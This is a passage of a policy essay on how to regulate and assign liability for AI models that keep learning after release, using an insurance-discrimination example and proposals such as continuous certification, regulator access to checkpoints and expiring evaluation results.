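### Who is responsible for what users have taught a model

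Wilf-Townsend argues that continuous learning creates problems for both main approaches to regulating AI. One approach is to regulate models, often based on how much computing power was used to train them. This works less well if a model gains abilities in use, because its original training no longer indicates what it can do. If every user's copy learns separately, there could also be as many models as users, and an audit before release would cover only the version they all started from.

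The other approach is to set rules for how the companies that develop models work. This is attractive because these companies know the most about their models and control them. If users change a model after release, they take over some of that control without knowing as much about the model. Rules about a company's conduct before release would then miss some important decisions.

Wilf-Townsend uses an insurance tool to illustrate the problem. A laboratory trains a model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company retrains it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the tool and gradually, unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to detect it. The laboratory knew most about the risk but did not cause the change, and the software company chose to bring the model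 into an industry where discrimination is a known danger.

The AI Act covers part of this question if the tool sets prices for life or health insurance, which is a high-risk use. The software company gave the model that purpose, so the company is the provider and must assess and monitor the tool. Under the Omnibus, the original system's provider must tell the new provider about known failures and give it access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The agent would become the provider only by making a substantial modification. Ordinary use probably doesn't count as one, especially if the software company designed the tool to learn from that use.

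These duties to a regulator don't determine who compensates the client. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the cause, such as a software update, was within its control. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination alone, so the client would have to rely on discrimination law.

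In this example, the software company should bear most of the responsibility. It decided that the agent's behaviour would train the model, and it could have tested each new version on pairs of clients who differed only in race. The agent should be liable for deliberately teaching the model to discriminate, or for ignoring a warning. The laboratory should be liable if it hid a known weakness.

The argument about lost control is less convincing when a company runs the training. Cursor's users influence Composer, but Cursor chooses the reward, trains the model and releases each checkpoint. Control does spread among many people when they download a model and let it learn on their own computers, and the original developer may not know that those versions exist.

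### Certification that continues, rules for the process and results that expire

Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor models continuously as they change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests going further with continuous certification, in which regulators watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of relying on a single approval. Outsiders would then notice harmful changes sooner.

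But a regulator would need people who could interpret what they saw. If twenty developers each produced a checkpoint every five hours, there would be about 35,000 a year, so approvals could queue up as they did for bank models. A developer could also claim that the regulator's silence meant approval. If each user had a personal copy, monitoring the models would also mean monitoring how people used them, a privacy problem that Wilf-Townsend raises too.

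Giving regulators access to models on demand would avoid much of this. The Omnibus already lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and to keep relevant data. The office could pick a checkpoint at random and run its own tests. But a regulator has to issue an order to keep data before the developer deletes the conversations used to train an update, so it should agree on a retention period with the developer before learning starts.

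A second proposal is to regulate how developers let their models change, a possibility Wilf-Townsend also mentions. The law could require an approved plan, limits on change relative to a fixed reference model, and a log that outsiders can check. This suits centrally trained models because the same few rules cover every checkpoint. But tests can miss a harmful change, so following an approved process should not protect a developer from liability for harm.

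The Initiative also wants evaluators to state how long their results remain valid. As with the triggers for a batch review, a result could expire on a set date, after a set number of updates, or once the model is a set distance from the evaluated checkpoint, whichever comes first.

If nothing happens when evaluation results expire, developers will keep using them. The obvious remedy is to stop releases while allowing learning to continue in a sealed environment. But if an evaluation takes three weeks, a model that updates every five hours will have updated about 100 more times by the end. The developer would have to release the checkpoint that the evaluators tested and discard or retest the later ones. It could avoid most of the delay by starting the next evaluation before the current results expire.

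For a model that one company trains and hosts, the best approach seems to be to impose legal duties on the update process and make evaluations expire, so that new evaluations can catch problems the process misses. Neither would work well for copies that learn on people's own computers, where nobody could enforce a halt. The law could still require developers to test, before they publish a model's weights, how easily ordinary use weakens its safeguards. It could also hold companies that sell learning tools responsible for the data those tools learn from.
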